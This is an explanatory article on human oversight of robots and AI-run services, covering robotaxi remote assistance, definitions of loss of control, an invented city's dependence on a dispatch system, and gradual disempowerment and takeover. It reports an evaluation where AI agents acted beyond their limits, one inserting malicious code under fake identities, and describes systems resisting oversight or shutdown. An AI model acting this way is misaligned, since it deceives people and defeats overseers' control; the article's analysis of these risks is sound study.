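# Human oversight of robots in a society run by AI: how control is lost and how it could be regained

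## Robots in daily life and how people oversee them

Human oversight of robots means the ways people give goals to, watch, correct and stop machines that act in the physical world. In 2026 these machines include driverless taxis, warehouse and patrol robots, and a fast-growing number of humanoids, which have roughly human bodies and which their makers hope to sell for many kinds of work. These robots do tasks that people used to do, and people now have to decide what the robots may do, notice when they go wrong, and step in.

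A harder case is a whole society in which one AI system, acting through robots and software, runs transport, deliveries, care and utilities. People there would still hold legal authority, the recognised right to give orders, but they might not have practical control, the power to determine what happens. They would have lost control if they could no longer set goals and reliably get them carried out, even if they kept their legal authority. No such society exists, and no AI system governs a city or a country. Only partial cases exist, and the driverless taxi is the best documented.

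### Autonomy and the human role

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses, decides and acts in the physical world without a person directing each action. A welding arm on a car assembly line also works unattended, but it is deterministic, meaning that it follows fixed rules and produces the same result every time. Humanoids built for several jobs run on AI software that works with probabilities, as Mint reported in the summer of 2026, so nobody can list in advance everything they will do.

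People can still oversee robots that are autonomous in this sense, in roughly three ways. Under approval, often called having a human in the loop, the robot proposes an action and waits for a person to agree. Under monitoring, or having a human on the loop, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Under review, people write the rules in advance and examine the results afterwards, with nobody present in between. Approval takes human time for every action, and monitoring takes it for every robot in operation. Review can take little human time however many robots there are, but people discover any harm only after it has happened.

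Police and security robots mostly need a person's approval to use force. An April 2026 opinion piece in the Observer describes robot dogs that patrol American data centres and report anomalies, and a robotic dog that Nottinghamshire police are testing in sieges, where it enters first and officers make every decision about force. The piece draws a worldwide principle from these examples, that robots observe and humans decide. This is too broad, because a driverless taxi brakes, turns and pulls over without anyone's consent, and even a patrol robot can pick its own path through a crowd. Since the same machine can need approval for some acts and not others, it is more useful to ask which acts a person has to approve.

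Robotaxis also show an arrangement that fits none of the three. In remote assistance, people at a distance answer a robot's questions or suggest an action when it is unsure. In *Fleet response* (2024), Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, compared this to phoning a friend. In *Advice, not control* (2026), the company explained that its agents do not watch any car continuously. The driving software sends a request, an agent replies, and the software may use or reject the reply. Waymo told Congress that the onboard system remains the "primary, real-time authority", according to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The software therefore determines when a person gets involved, and an agent may never see a mistake that the software makes with confidence.

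Other companies give remote staff more to do. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that operators at the Chinese firms Baidu and WeRide can drive the cars remotely, and that Tesla's remote staff in Austin monitor the fleet and intervene when a car gets stuck. Tesla told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its operators can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. The office published answers from seven companies, including Tesla, in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

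The safety researcher Philip Koopman thinks the industry's distinction between advising and driving is misleading. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues that all robotaxis effectively have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. One incident supports him. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave it wrong information. Waymo's agents do not steer, as the company says, but the advice changed what the car did, and the software did not reject it even though it could have. This single case does not show how often bad advice has this effect.

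### The layers of oversight

Around any one robot there are several groups of people and devices with some power over it. From the nearest outward:

1. The user is the person the robot serves, such as a rider or a patient. Users choose the destination or the task and have little say in how the machine carries it out. On Waymo's help page, the car pulls over if the software determines that this is safest, and the rider's part is to stay belted in and contact support.

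2. An emergency stop is a control that halts a machine at once, independently of its normal software. Humanoid makers count it as the first of several safeguards, Mint reports, although a two-legged robot weighing close to 200 pounds can crush someone if it loses power and falls. An international standard on that danger should appear by mid-2028.

3. Remote assistance comes next. It exists because streets keep producing situations for which the cars "have no script", in the words of The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Requests can also arrive all together, as they did in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when The Spokesman-Review reported a "concentrated spike" of them.

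4. The operating company writes the software, staffs the remote centres and decides where the fleet runs. Its reach is much wider than an agent's. In 2026 Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, as Hubbard (2026) recounts in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, and a single decision was enough to change the whole fleet's routes.

5. The regulator grants permission, collects data and can restrict a service. In California, Waymo had to ask the state's Public Utilities Commission before it could add a vehicle type to its paid driverless service. In China the industry ministry announced a consultation on a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids, 24 Chasa reported in early December 2026. The draft sets out the duties of developers, manufacturers and operators.

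6. A court decides who pays after harm, and can order a company or a public body to do something or to stop. It acts only when someone brings a case.

7. The legislature makes the rules that regulators and courts apply, and it can demand explanations. A US Senate committee questioned Waymo's safety chief in February 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino 'response agents' for help* (2026). Markey afterwards called for federal oversight of the remote helpers, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). In July a federal lawmaker proposed standards to keep robotaxis out of the way of emergency crews, which Pho (2026) describes in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*.

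The inner layers of oversight act within seconds on a single robot, mostly by stopping it or helping it past an obstacle. They have almost no influence over the fleet's purpose. The outer layers can change that purpose, but they take months or years and act on companies, which then have to change the robots. A legislature's order changes how robots behave on the street only if everyone in between passes it on and the software does what its operators intend.

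A higher rank does not bring better information either. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often remote staff intervene, but the California regulator's figures for the third quarter of 2026 give a partial answer for Waymo. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops at which the remote team helped a car, about 4 for every 100 rides, or an average of 73 an hour across the state. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the need for help grew with the distance driven, including the distance driven empty. These figures cover one company in one state, and they may leave out questions that an agent answered while the car kept moving.

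### How far robots had spread by late 2026

Waymo is the largest robotaxi operator in the United States. On 17 February 2026, it reported a fleet of 3,000 cars giving over 400,000 rides a week, with about 70 remote agents on duty at any time. It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). By the end of October, *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (Infobae, 2026) put the total at 15.

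Press accounts now put Waymo's fleet at over 4,000 cars and its paid rides at about 500,000 a week. Waymo publishes no breakdown of its fleet by city, but partial estimates are consistent with that total. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reports Bloomberg's estimates for 1 September: over 1,200 cars in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles, over 500 in Phoenix, and only dozens in some of the newest cities. The ten largest fleets on that list add up to at least 3,600. The evidence for rides is firmer. According to Hubbard, the California regulator's data show about 357,000 a week in that state alone in September. Growth has been uneven. Californian rides fell 3% from the second quarter to the third, and nearly half the miles the cars drove had no passenger aboard.

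Baidu's Apollo Go service in China is of comparable size. Baidu (2026) reported 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter, or roughly 246,000 a week. The service had reached 30 cities by October, according to an article on Baidu's quarterly results (Yang, 2026). That number seems to include places such as London, where the cars are still on trial. These are company figures, and "city" can mean anything from a few test streets to a whole metropolitan area.

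The business is still small compared with the companies that run it. Infobae reports that Alphabet's division for newer ventures, best known for Waymo, brought in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, about 0.3% of group revenue, and lost $2.05 billion.

Humanoids are at an earlier stage, and the numbers for them are easy to misread. *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a Chinese ministry official said on 19 October that production had passed 40,000 by the end of June and should exceed 100,000 for the year. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (China Economic Net, 2026) reports that in August the head of an industry body also gave a figure of 40,000, but for shipments in the first half, and said this was 97% of the world total.

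Neither figure is a count of robots doing regular work. The ministry describes testing and deployment in more than 300 kinds of setting, including household services, and the industry body describes trial factory lines. In the United States, Mint found that humanoids were only starting to enter factories and warehouses. One maker's machines still worked inside a Plexiglas cage, and some companies planned to move into private homes later. The evidence from robotaxis is therefore about machines that strangers meet in traffic every day, while almost any claim about robots that care for people at home is extrapolation.

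### An invented city

Since nobody can observe a society run by AI, it helps to fix an imaginary one and do the arithmetic on it. The city has 500,000 inhabitants and 20,000 robots, one for every 25 people:

| Robots | Number | Inhabitants per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 4,000 | 125 |
| Delivery machines | 6,000 | 83 |
| Home-care robots | 8,000 | 63 |
| Machines in utilities and warehouses | 2,000 | 250 |

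A single software program, the dispatch system, assigns every robot its next job. Forty remote supervisors are on duty at any time, and an elected council keeps full legal authority over the whole operation.

The invented city's 4,000 cars are about as many as Waymo has in its entire fleet, according to press accounts, and more than three times the number in San Francisco, where Waymo has the most cars. The 2026 figures include no counterpart to the city's 8,000 home-care robots. The single dispatch system is probably the largest departure from the present. Today's fleets belong to competing companies with separate software, so a fault at one company leaves the others running. In the invented city, a fault in dispatch can affect the cars, deliveries, care and water supply at once.

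Staffing is also thin, with 40 supervisors for 20,000 robots, or 500 robots each. Waymo's February figures work out to about 43 cars per agent, and Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, a rule they have since loosened, according to Human Progress. Even if only the cars ever needed help, each supervisor would still have 100 of them, more than twice Waymo's ratio. The comparison is loose because a stuck taxi and a robot lifting a patient out of bed raise different questions and take different amounts of time to deal with.

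The council can pass rules for the robots, set the budget, replace the operating company and order a shutdown of the whole system. The law gives the dispatch system no powers of its own.

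## What it means to have lost control

The council of the invented city has the legal authority to order every robot to stop. Whether it also has practical control depends partly on the facts and partly on how control is defined. Most official definitions of loss of control describe people losing control of an AI system. A society that runs on AI needs a wider definition, because its people could fail to get what they decide on even if every machine follows its instructions.

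### Definitions in reports and laws

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that 30 countries commissioned, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems, which can do many kinds of task, coming to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities that an international group of experts agreed in 2025, uses almost the same wording but applies it to "advanced AI systems such as AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report for the same core idea, AI systems operating outside human control.

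Other definitions do not mention whether control can be regained. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, written by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) for the research organisation RAND, describes situations in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers the risk that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, lists loss of control among the incidents that developers have to identify, respond to and report.

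| Definition | Needs a superhuman system? | Needs hostile behaviour? | Needs irreversibility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | No | No | Nearly: no clear path back |
| Singapore Consensus | Unclear ("such as AGI") | No | Nearly: no clear path back |
| RAND | No | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | No | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not |

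The entries for SB 53 are inferences from the duty the law creates. A developer could hardly respond to an incident that had made recovery impossible, and it would often have to report an incident before knowing why the model acted as it did.

None of the five definitions requires hostility. They differ mainly on irreversibility. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, illustrate the difference with an AI coding system that wiped a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing. Read literally, the EU Code covers this case because the user could not reliably direct the system, but the Safety Report's definition excludes it because people regained control easily. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include incidents this small, since they classed loss of control as a systemic risk, one with a significant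 impact on the European market. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sets an even lower threshold. One of its criteria is that a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which, read literally, would include a single delivery robot on a forbidden street.

Anyone asking how people could regain control has to choose between these definitions. If losing control means having no clear path back, then a city that restores its care service after three chaotic weeks never lost control, and a recovery plan is useful only in nearly hopeless cases. The looser definitions allow for degrees of loss and for recovery, but Stix and colleagues point out the risk that people will stop listening to warnings if every malfunction counts as a loss of control.

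The 2025 Safety Report distinguished two ways of losing control, which the House of Lords Library summarised for a parliamentary debate in January 2026. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising real oversight. The system's decisions may be too fast, complex or opaque to follow, people may trust automated decisions too much, or competition may push organisations to automate more than they can supervise. In active loss of control, the system works against oversight. People may have designed it to resist control, perhaps to protect it from interference, or its behaviour may conflict with what they intended, which researchers call misalignment. One kind of loss can follow the other, and an overseer who has stopped monitoring a system is less likely to notice when it starts to evade oversight.

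### Three degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues tried to put the disagreement in order by asking how bad a loss of control would have to be. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. Each scenario got a place on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, both by stopping the system and by halting whatever process it has set off. From the result they derived three degrees:

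- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as an event can be. The four scenarios in this class all end in human extinction.

The boundaries are set by the dollar value of the damage. The scale runs from $1 (a score of 0) to $550 trillion (a score of 100), and a scenario's score is 100 × log₁₀(dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴). Deviation ends at $1.4 billion, or a score of 62, a threshold adapted from a 2011 US assessment of national risks. Because the scale is logarithmic, a score of 62 represents only about 1/390,000 of the damage at a score of 100.

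For the invented city, the $1.4 billion threshold comes to $2,800 per inhabitant. A dispatch failure that cost everyone $2,000 would therefore be a deviation, which Stix and colleagues do not treat as loss of control proper. They set the threshold there because none of the concrete scenarios fell below it. This is weak support, because they had selected works about the implications of future AI progress, and people who write about catastrophe seldom describe smaller harms, such as a month of disruption in a medium-sized city.

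Stix and colleagues found persistence hard to price separately, so they used the same dollar estimate for both of the chart's axes. Each scenario's two scores are therefore identical, and the chart cannot show an event that is mild but permanent. They also excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain for their method. The scale has no place for a population that is fed, housed and unable to change anything about how it lives, whose harm could be small in dollars but permanent. The degrees are useful for ranking emergencies but much less useful for deciding whether a council still governs. Stix and colleagues also warn that control can be lost gradually, which makes the moment of loss hard to pinpoint, especially in advance.

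### Control as setting and getting goals

Chin and colleagues define control before they define its loss. People are in control if they can "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states. Nobody controls the sunrise, since it happens whatever anyone does. A person who hopes to win the lottery does not control the outcome either, because winning would be luck.

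They call whoever sets the goals the entity, and whatever the entity uses to achieve them the system. The two can overlap. In the invented city, the council is an entity, and its system includes officials, the operating company, the 40 supervisors, the dispatch software and the robots. Every resident is also an entity with their own goals.

Chin and colleagues express this as a function f(g, s), which takes a goal g and a system s and returns "yes" if that system would reliably achieve that goal. An entity controls a goal if the function returns "yes" for at least one system available to it. It can therefore control one goal but not another that sounds similar. For example, the council might be able to stop every robot tonight but have no way to do that and also get breakfast to the people whom 8,000 home-care robots look after. It would then control the first goal but not the second, even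 though the law permits it to order both.

The first of four conditions for control is that the entity can set goals and change them. A government that cannot convene, or that is deadlocked on every vote, fails this condition completely. An entity fails it partially if it is deadlocked on only one subject or keeps choosing goals that are out of reach. Being able to change goals matters because they form a hierarchy, from broad ideals through strategy and tactics down to daily operations, and giving up a lower goal often saves a higher one. For example, a traveller stuck in traffic can book a later flight and still have the holiday. An expensive AI system can take this flexibility away. Chin and colleagues describe organisations that buy a system to pursue certain goals and later find that changing those goals would cost too much, or that the system cannot readily pursue different ones. A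 council in that position could freely debate new priorities but still be stuck with the ones it had when it signed the contract.

Next, the system needs a working control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. Any of these steps can fail independently. Chin and colleagues give the example of a bus company that judges demand from the users of its app and cuts routes that elderly passengers depend on. Its sensing is at fault, although its data on app users may be accurate. Decisions fail when the decision-maker is paralysed or sticks to a plan that new information has made obsolete. Interventions fail when they come too late or in the wrong place. The decision step also needs a good model of the surroundings, a result that Roger Conant and the cybernetician Ross Ashby published in 1970. Without such a model, the decision-maker can only guess what an order will do.

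A control loop can run perfectly and still be too weak for its job. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a controller needs enough different responses to meet the disturbances it faces. A heating system with a flawless thermostat fails in a blizzard if the boiler is too small, and it fails in ordinary weather if it takes the temperature only once a year. Only the responses a system will use count, and these can be far fewer than the ones it has. Chin and colleagues note that in 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so when an incident occurred outside them, Switzerland had to call on the French and Italians. Many simultaneous disturbances can also overwhelm a controller that could deal with any one of them. If one in 20 of the city's robots needed help at the same moment, 40 supervisors would receive 1,000 requests, or 25 each.

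The last condition concerns the goals of the system's parts. Two goals are aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other. If a delivery company pays drivers for every barcode they scan at an address, some drivers may scan the barcodes and keep the parcels. In the city, a company paid for each completed care visit could let its robots log a visit on entering the flat, so its records would look excellent even though some residents had not been washed. Parts on the same level can also have conflicting goals, as when one manager hires people to raise output while another dismisses people to cut costs.

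The four conditions overlap, as Chin and colleagues admit. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal could not cope with cold, which is a lack of variety. But NASA launched that morning partly because it was under pressure to fly often, a goal that conflicted with flying safely. The accident fits both conditions, and each suggests a different repair.

A more serious weakness is that Chin and colleagues set no standard for "plausible" or "reliable", leaving both to the context and to whoever sets the goal. A council could therefore keep meeting the definition of control by asking for less each year. Even so, the definition suits a society run by AI better than the official ones do, because it covers people who are losing influence while the machines behave properly, and it allows for them to regain that influence.

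### Who has lost control, and of what

On this account, control is always relative to who has it and at what level. Chin and colleagues use the Titanic as an example. Its captain lost the ship and his life, while some of the survivors lost their luggage and their schedule but still reached America, the goal they cared about most. Similar differences arise every day in the city. A woman whose care robot arrives at noon instead of eight has lost control of her morning, even if the council's care budget and overall targets are where it wants them. The council could also lose control of transport policy for years while most riders still got where they asked to go.

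One side can lose control without another gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts that face more AI-generated fake evidence than they can check, and the Swedish payments company Klarna, which replaced much of its customer service with an AI assistant. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. For a while Klarna could not reliably achieve what it wanted, though the chatbot had not taken over the company. Klarna recovered because there were still people it could hire.

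If a fault froze the dispatch system, the city would lose control of its transport, deliveries, care and part of its water supply in one morning, and the software would not gain control of them. The Safety Report's definition does not clearly cover this case, because it requires a system that operates outside anyone's control, and a frozen system is not operating. Control can also be lost slowly without anyone or anything gaining it. One example is gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over one task after another until they have little influence left.

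### A test for a single action

Chin and colleagues consider control over months and years, but a supervisor watching one robot needs a quicker test. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a 2026 opinion piece about military systems in Eurasia Review, contains a practical standard: accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain any consequential action outside the system's authorised scope, in the time available. If people need a time D to detect the problem, C to choose what to do, I to intervene and V to verify the effect, control requires D + C + I + V to be shorter than the time before unacceptable harm. A supervisor who needs 90 seconds for all four steps can redirect a parcel, but is too slow to help when a care robot is about to drop someone.

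The test does not depend on motive, so nobody has to prove that a machine meant to disobey. It also separates three easily confused findings. Evidence that a system exceeded its authority establishes a violation, but establishing a failure of control requires evidence that people could not contain the system in time. If the evidence is missing or unreliable, control is unverified. According to the piece, operators in high-stakes work should then reduce the system's permissions, even if nothing has visibly gone wrong.

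One incident it recounts shows why this is useful. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to get it approved. The project's maintainer refused it. After detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, and it found no resulting harm. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers' cyber safeguards were off. By the test, the agents clearly violated their limits and people contained them. But the maintainer had no part in the evaluation, so one of the checks that worked was outside the institute's own oversight.

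Passing this test is necessary for control of a society but far from sufficient. A council might be able to halt any robot within seconds and still have no way to get the care service it voted for. The standard also comes from an opinion piece, which proposed it for defence programmes. A city with 20,000 robots would need a separate time limit for each kind of harm.

### The city and two stories

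Suppose the council orders the home-care robots to visit the frailest residents first. The dispatch system confirms the order, but three months later the sequence of visits has not changed, though nobody has come to serious harm. By Chin and colleagues' definition, the council has lost control of that goal, at least until it finds another way to achieve it. One could argue the same under the EU Code, since the council could not reliably direct the software. On Apollo's scale this is a deviation, with harm far below $1.4 billion. By the Safety Report's standard the council has not lost control, because it can replace the operating company and so has a clear path to regaining control. These judgments are compatible because they concern different questions. A council that asked only whether it could still recover control would overlook the frail residents who had waited three months.

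Fiction can test definitions in a way that real cases cannot, because the author has settled all the facts, but it is not evidence of what would happen. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground cells, and a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation. When the music develops a fault, the main character, Vashti, complains to a committee, which assures her that it will be repaired. It is not, and after a while she stops minding the noise. Then the apparatus that repairs the Machine needs repair itself. Nobody understands the whole Machine, and when it stops, the people underground die, though a few outcasts live on at the surface.

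Forster's Machine is not obviously superhuman. It uses force against people who leave, but the catastrophe comes from decay and from people's inability to repair anything, which makes it a story of passive loss. Apollo's measure of damage puts the disaster at the end, while Chin and colleagues' definition puts the loss of control much earlier, at the first complaint that no one could act on. Their definition is harder to apply once Vashti grows used to the noise. If control means getting what one wants, then someone who comes to want whatever she gets is in control again. Their partial answer is what they call goal drift, the slow movement of everyday goals away from a person's deeper ones. It works as long as she keeps some deeper ideal to compare with. Once her ideals have moved as well, the definition can't be used to identify the loss unless someone else remembers what people used to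 want.

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) describes humanoid robots that never break down. They arrive in a small town under a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take over the work, forbid anything risky, and operate on the brains of people who stay unhappy. Their inventor, Sledge, had made the directive impossible to change so that nobody could misuse the robots. He tries to destroy the central machine that runs them, but fails.

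This is active loss of control without malice, because the robots resist everyone who tries to stop them but do so to protect people. Sledge set a goal and achieved it, with better sensing, decisions and variety than the city's council has. He lost control because he could not set a different goal afterwards. Williamson's town also shows a problem with measuring loss in dollars. The robots do excellent work and keep everyone alive, so the economic damage might be close to nothing even though the persistence is total. The invented city starts out far from this situation, since its council can change the rules and no law or directive protects the dispatch system from being replaced.

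### Three objections

Chin and colleagues argue that people have control in the sense that matters if they shape incentives and conditions and reliably get the results they wanted. They are replying to the view, which they attribute to Lee (2021), that people never had control and so cannot lose it. Watson and Brezovec (2025) hold a related view about society at large, that outsiders can disturb a political system but never command it. These views are right if control has to be complete, and Chin and colleagues agree that no one has ever had complete control.

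How well this reply works depends on whose control is in question. A city council has a record of whether it could keep the buses running and the elderly fed before the robots came, so its control then and now can be compared. Humanity as a whole, by Chin and colleagues' own description, has no seat of authority and no loop that anyone designed. They can point to the ban on the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, where countries noticed a danger, agreed on a response and carried it out. This is a good example, but they would need many more like it to show that humanity was generally in control. Both kinds of claim need a baseline, but claims that humanity is losing control therefore deserve more suspicion than claims about a particular government.

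Nyholm (2022) argues that control over oneself is usually good but control over others can be terrible, as in slavery, so some forms of control over AI systems might also be wrong. Vacek (2023) answers that limited but considerable control over them is still desirable. Chin and colleagues avoid part of this dispute because they want people to keep control of the things they care about, which may not require commanding the machines. But Nyholm's objection also applies to control over people. A council with perfect command of 8,000 robots inside people's homes would have a great deal of power over the residents. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that a government can strengthen its own control at its citizens' expense, which under their definition is a gain for the government. The aim of returning control to "people" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which people and what limits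 bind them.

Di Nucci (2020) describes a control paradox, in which more control in one area tends to mean less in another. For example, a shepherd moves the whole flock by leaving individual sheep to the dog. Chin and colleagues find the same trade-off between alignment and variety, because every rule that keeps part of the system in line also removes some of its possible responses. If the city's 40 supervisors had to approve every action of 20,000 robots, the care visits would stop. Handing over details therefore doesn't mean that control has been lost, and taking them all back could cause a loss of control. But delegation has limits, because the shepherd must also be able to call the dog off. The council doesn't need a say in individual robots' routes as long as it can find out which routes are causing trouble and change them.

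## How a system gains practical control without seizing power

The council could lose the ability to change those routes through a series of decisions that were each sensible at the time, without anyone breaking a law or the dispatch system resisting anyone. Those decisions would increase people's dependence on the system, meaning the harm they would suffer if it stopped, given the substitutes they still have.

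### How dependence builds up

Suppose 16,000 residents of the invented city each need one care visit a day. A human carer can make eight visits a day, so 2,000 carers did all the work before the robots came. Now the 8,000 home-care robots make two visits each. They are punctual and cheap, and most residents like them. At first the council keeps every carer, which gives it a full manual fallback, meaning people, tools and procedures that can deliver a service without the system. But it is paying twice for the same visits, so it lets carers go when budgets tighten.

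| Year | Carers still employed | Visits they could make each day | Visits missed each day if the robots stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 16,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 14,400 |

The robots do the same work in year 8 as in year 1, but by year 8 a stoppage would leave 90% of residents without a visit.

Each cut is easy to defend. If a carer costs $50,000 a year, going from 1,000 carers to 200 saves $40 million a year. If the council puts the chance of a week-long stoppage at 2% a year, the cut adds an average of 896 missed visits a year. Keeping the 800 carers would cost about $45,000 for each missed visit avoided, and few finance committees would pay that. But this calculation counts the carers only as insurance against a breakdown. It leaves out that employing them also let the council refuse the operating company's proposals, a benefit that no budget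 records.

Other services then come to rely on the robots. The hospital sends patients home a day earlier because a robot will check on them. Pharmacies close their counters because delivery machines bring the medicine, and the care office stops keeping its own list of who needs insulin. The table is now too optimistic, because the remaining carers would not know whom to visit first, and people get worse at a job they rarely practise.

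At this point, refusing the system's decisions becomes disruptive. Suppose the dispatch system moves the frailest residents' visits from morning to afternoon, and the council objects. The operating company answers that the old timetable no longer fits the hospital's discharge hours and that a new one needs six weeks of testing. The council can accept the afternoon visits or disrupt the hospital. After a few such disputes, the council may stop objecting. The dispatch system then determines when people get care, although the law still gives it no powers.

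Older technologies have locked people in too. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that a choice often becomes hard to reverse more because of sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate than because it was technically superior. The United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges before its Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. Jedlička also expects people whose living depends on AI, from employees to infrastructure suppliers, to defend it politically.

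*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a similar process in individuals. People hand over more decisions as AI gets better, until deciding for themselves would only bring worse results. It is then irrational to refuse to hand over any single decision, even if the person would rather not have handed over all of them.

Klarna took the early steps with its customer service and could still turn back. The city in year 8 would find that harder.

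### Why institutions might stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to whole societies. It argues that markets and governments serve people reasonably well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to work, pay taxes and enforce rules, so they have to keep people healthy, educated and fairly cooperative. Nobody designed this second safeguard, and it is easy to overlook because every society has had it. If AI replaces human labour and thinking, institutions will need people less, and people will be less able to steer them.

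Most people's influence over the economy comes from the wages they earn and spend. Employers have several reasons to replace workers with AI. Competitors may do it first, software can be copied at once while a nurse takes years to train, and regulation usually lags behind. People also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes human workers scarcer and replacing them more attractive. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks even though they may get richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the second outcome, with displaced workers unable to afford the basics. It treats the process as unintentional, with many systems involved and no single cause.

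In the past, ideas that left their followers unable to work or feed themselves tended to die out. If machines do the work and also produce much of what people read and watch, harmful ideas could survive much longer.

In their argument about the state, Kulveit and colleagues draw on the example of rentier states, whose governments live on income from oil or other resources. Such a government needs little tax from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. Revenue from automated companies could put many governments in that position, and robots could also replace soldiers and police, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. The oil comparison gives the argument some historical support but doesn't prove it, since Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

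Problems in one of the three domains can worsen problems in the others. In the city, money that once went to carers as wages now goes to the company that owns the robots, which can spend it on advertising that presents human care as old-fashioned and unsafe. Residents who come to believe this elect councillors who drop the minimum staffing rule, and the company's revenue rises again. Fixing a problem in one domain can also make people rely more on another. If the government taxes the company and pays everyone an income, residents depend on the government, which in turn depends on the company.

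These links could also work the other way. Residents with money and good information can elect a council that keeps the carers, so the argument must explain why the spiral would start downwards. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this to the falling need for human labour. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2026 forum post, argues that their framework depends on institutions being aligned with people well enough today for corrective feedback to work. A society that is already bad at recognising its problems would start with less protection than they suppose.

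### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues look at what a system can do, rather than at what people can no longer do without it. They distinguish its affordances, the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, from its permissions, the authorisations to use them. They expect economic and strategic pressure to widen both. Unless people manage this carefully, society will probably reach what they call a state of vulnerability, in which advanced AI systems have, or could obtain for themselves, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", an ordinary fault with no conflicting goal behind it.

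The city's dispatch system began with permission to assign jobs. The council then let it open front doors so that care robots could reach residents who had fallen. Later the council also let it close water mains, so that it could stop leaks at night, and install software on every robot overnight, so that it could fix bugs quickly. A wrong sign in a formula would only have sent taxis to the wrong streets when the system could just assign jobs, but with all four permissions a similar mistake could unlock thousands of homes, cut off the water and spread to 20,000 robots overnight.

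Stix and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a society in this state would never meet a threat of losing control, because faults would still occur even if researchers had solved misalignment. Their argument is theoretical and gives no probabilities. If the chance of such a threat were 2% every year, the chance of at least one would be 18% over ten years, pass 50% in year 35, and keep rising towards certainty. If people instead cut that 2% risk by a tenth each year, the chance of ever meeting one would stay at about 18%. The claim that a threat will eventually come therefore depends on safety not continuing to improve faster than permissions grow. Stix and colleagues want to hold the state of vulnerability in "perennial suspension" through testing, monitoring and emergency plans.

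### Sudden takeover and slow loss

Much writing about AI catastrophe describes a takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks what people would lose if that happened, and distinguishes three forms of disempowerment:

- **Domination** is illegitimate power over people, the ability to make them do things they would not otherwise do. A coach who directs a team with its consent has power over the players without dominating them.
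- **Incapacitation** is the loss of people's capacity to build good lives, with food, shelter and friends.
- **Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

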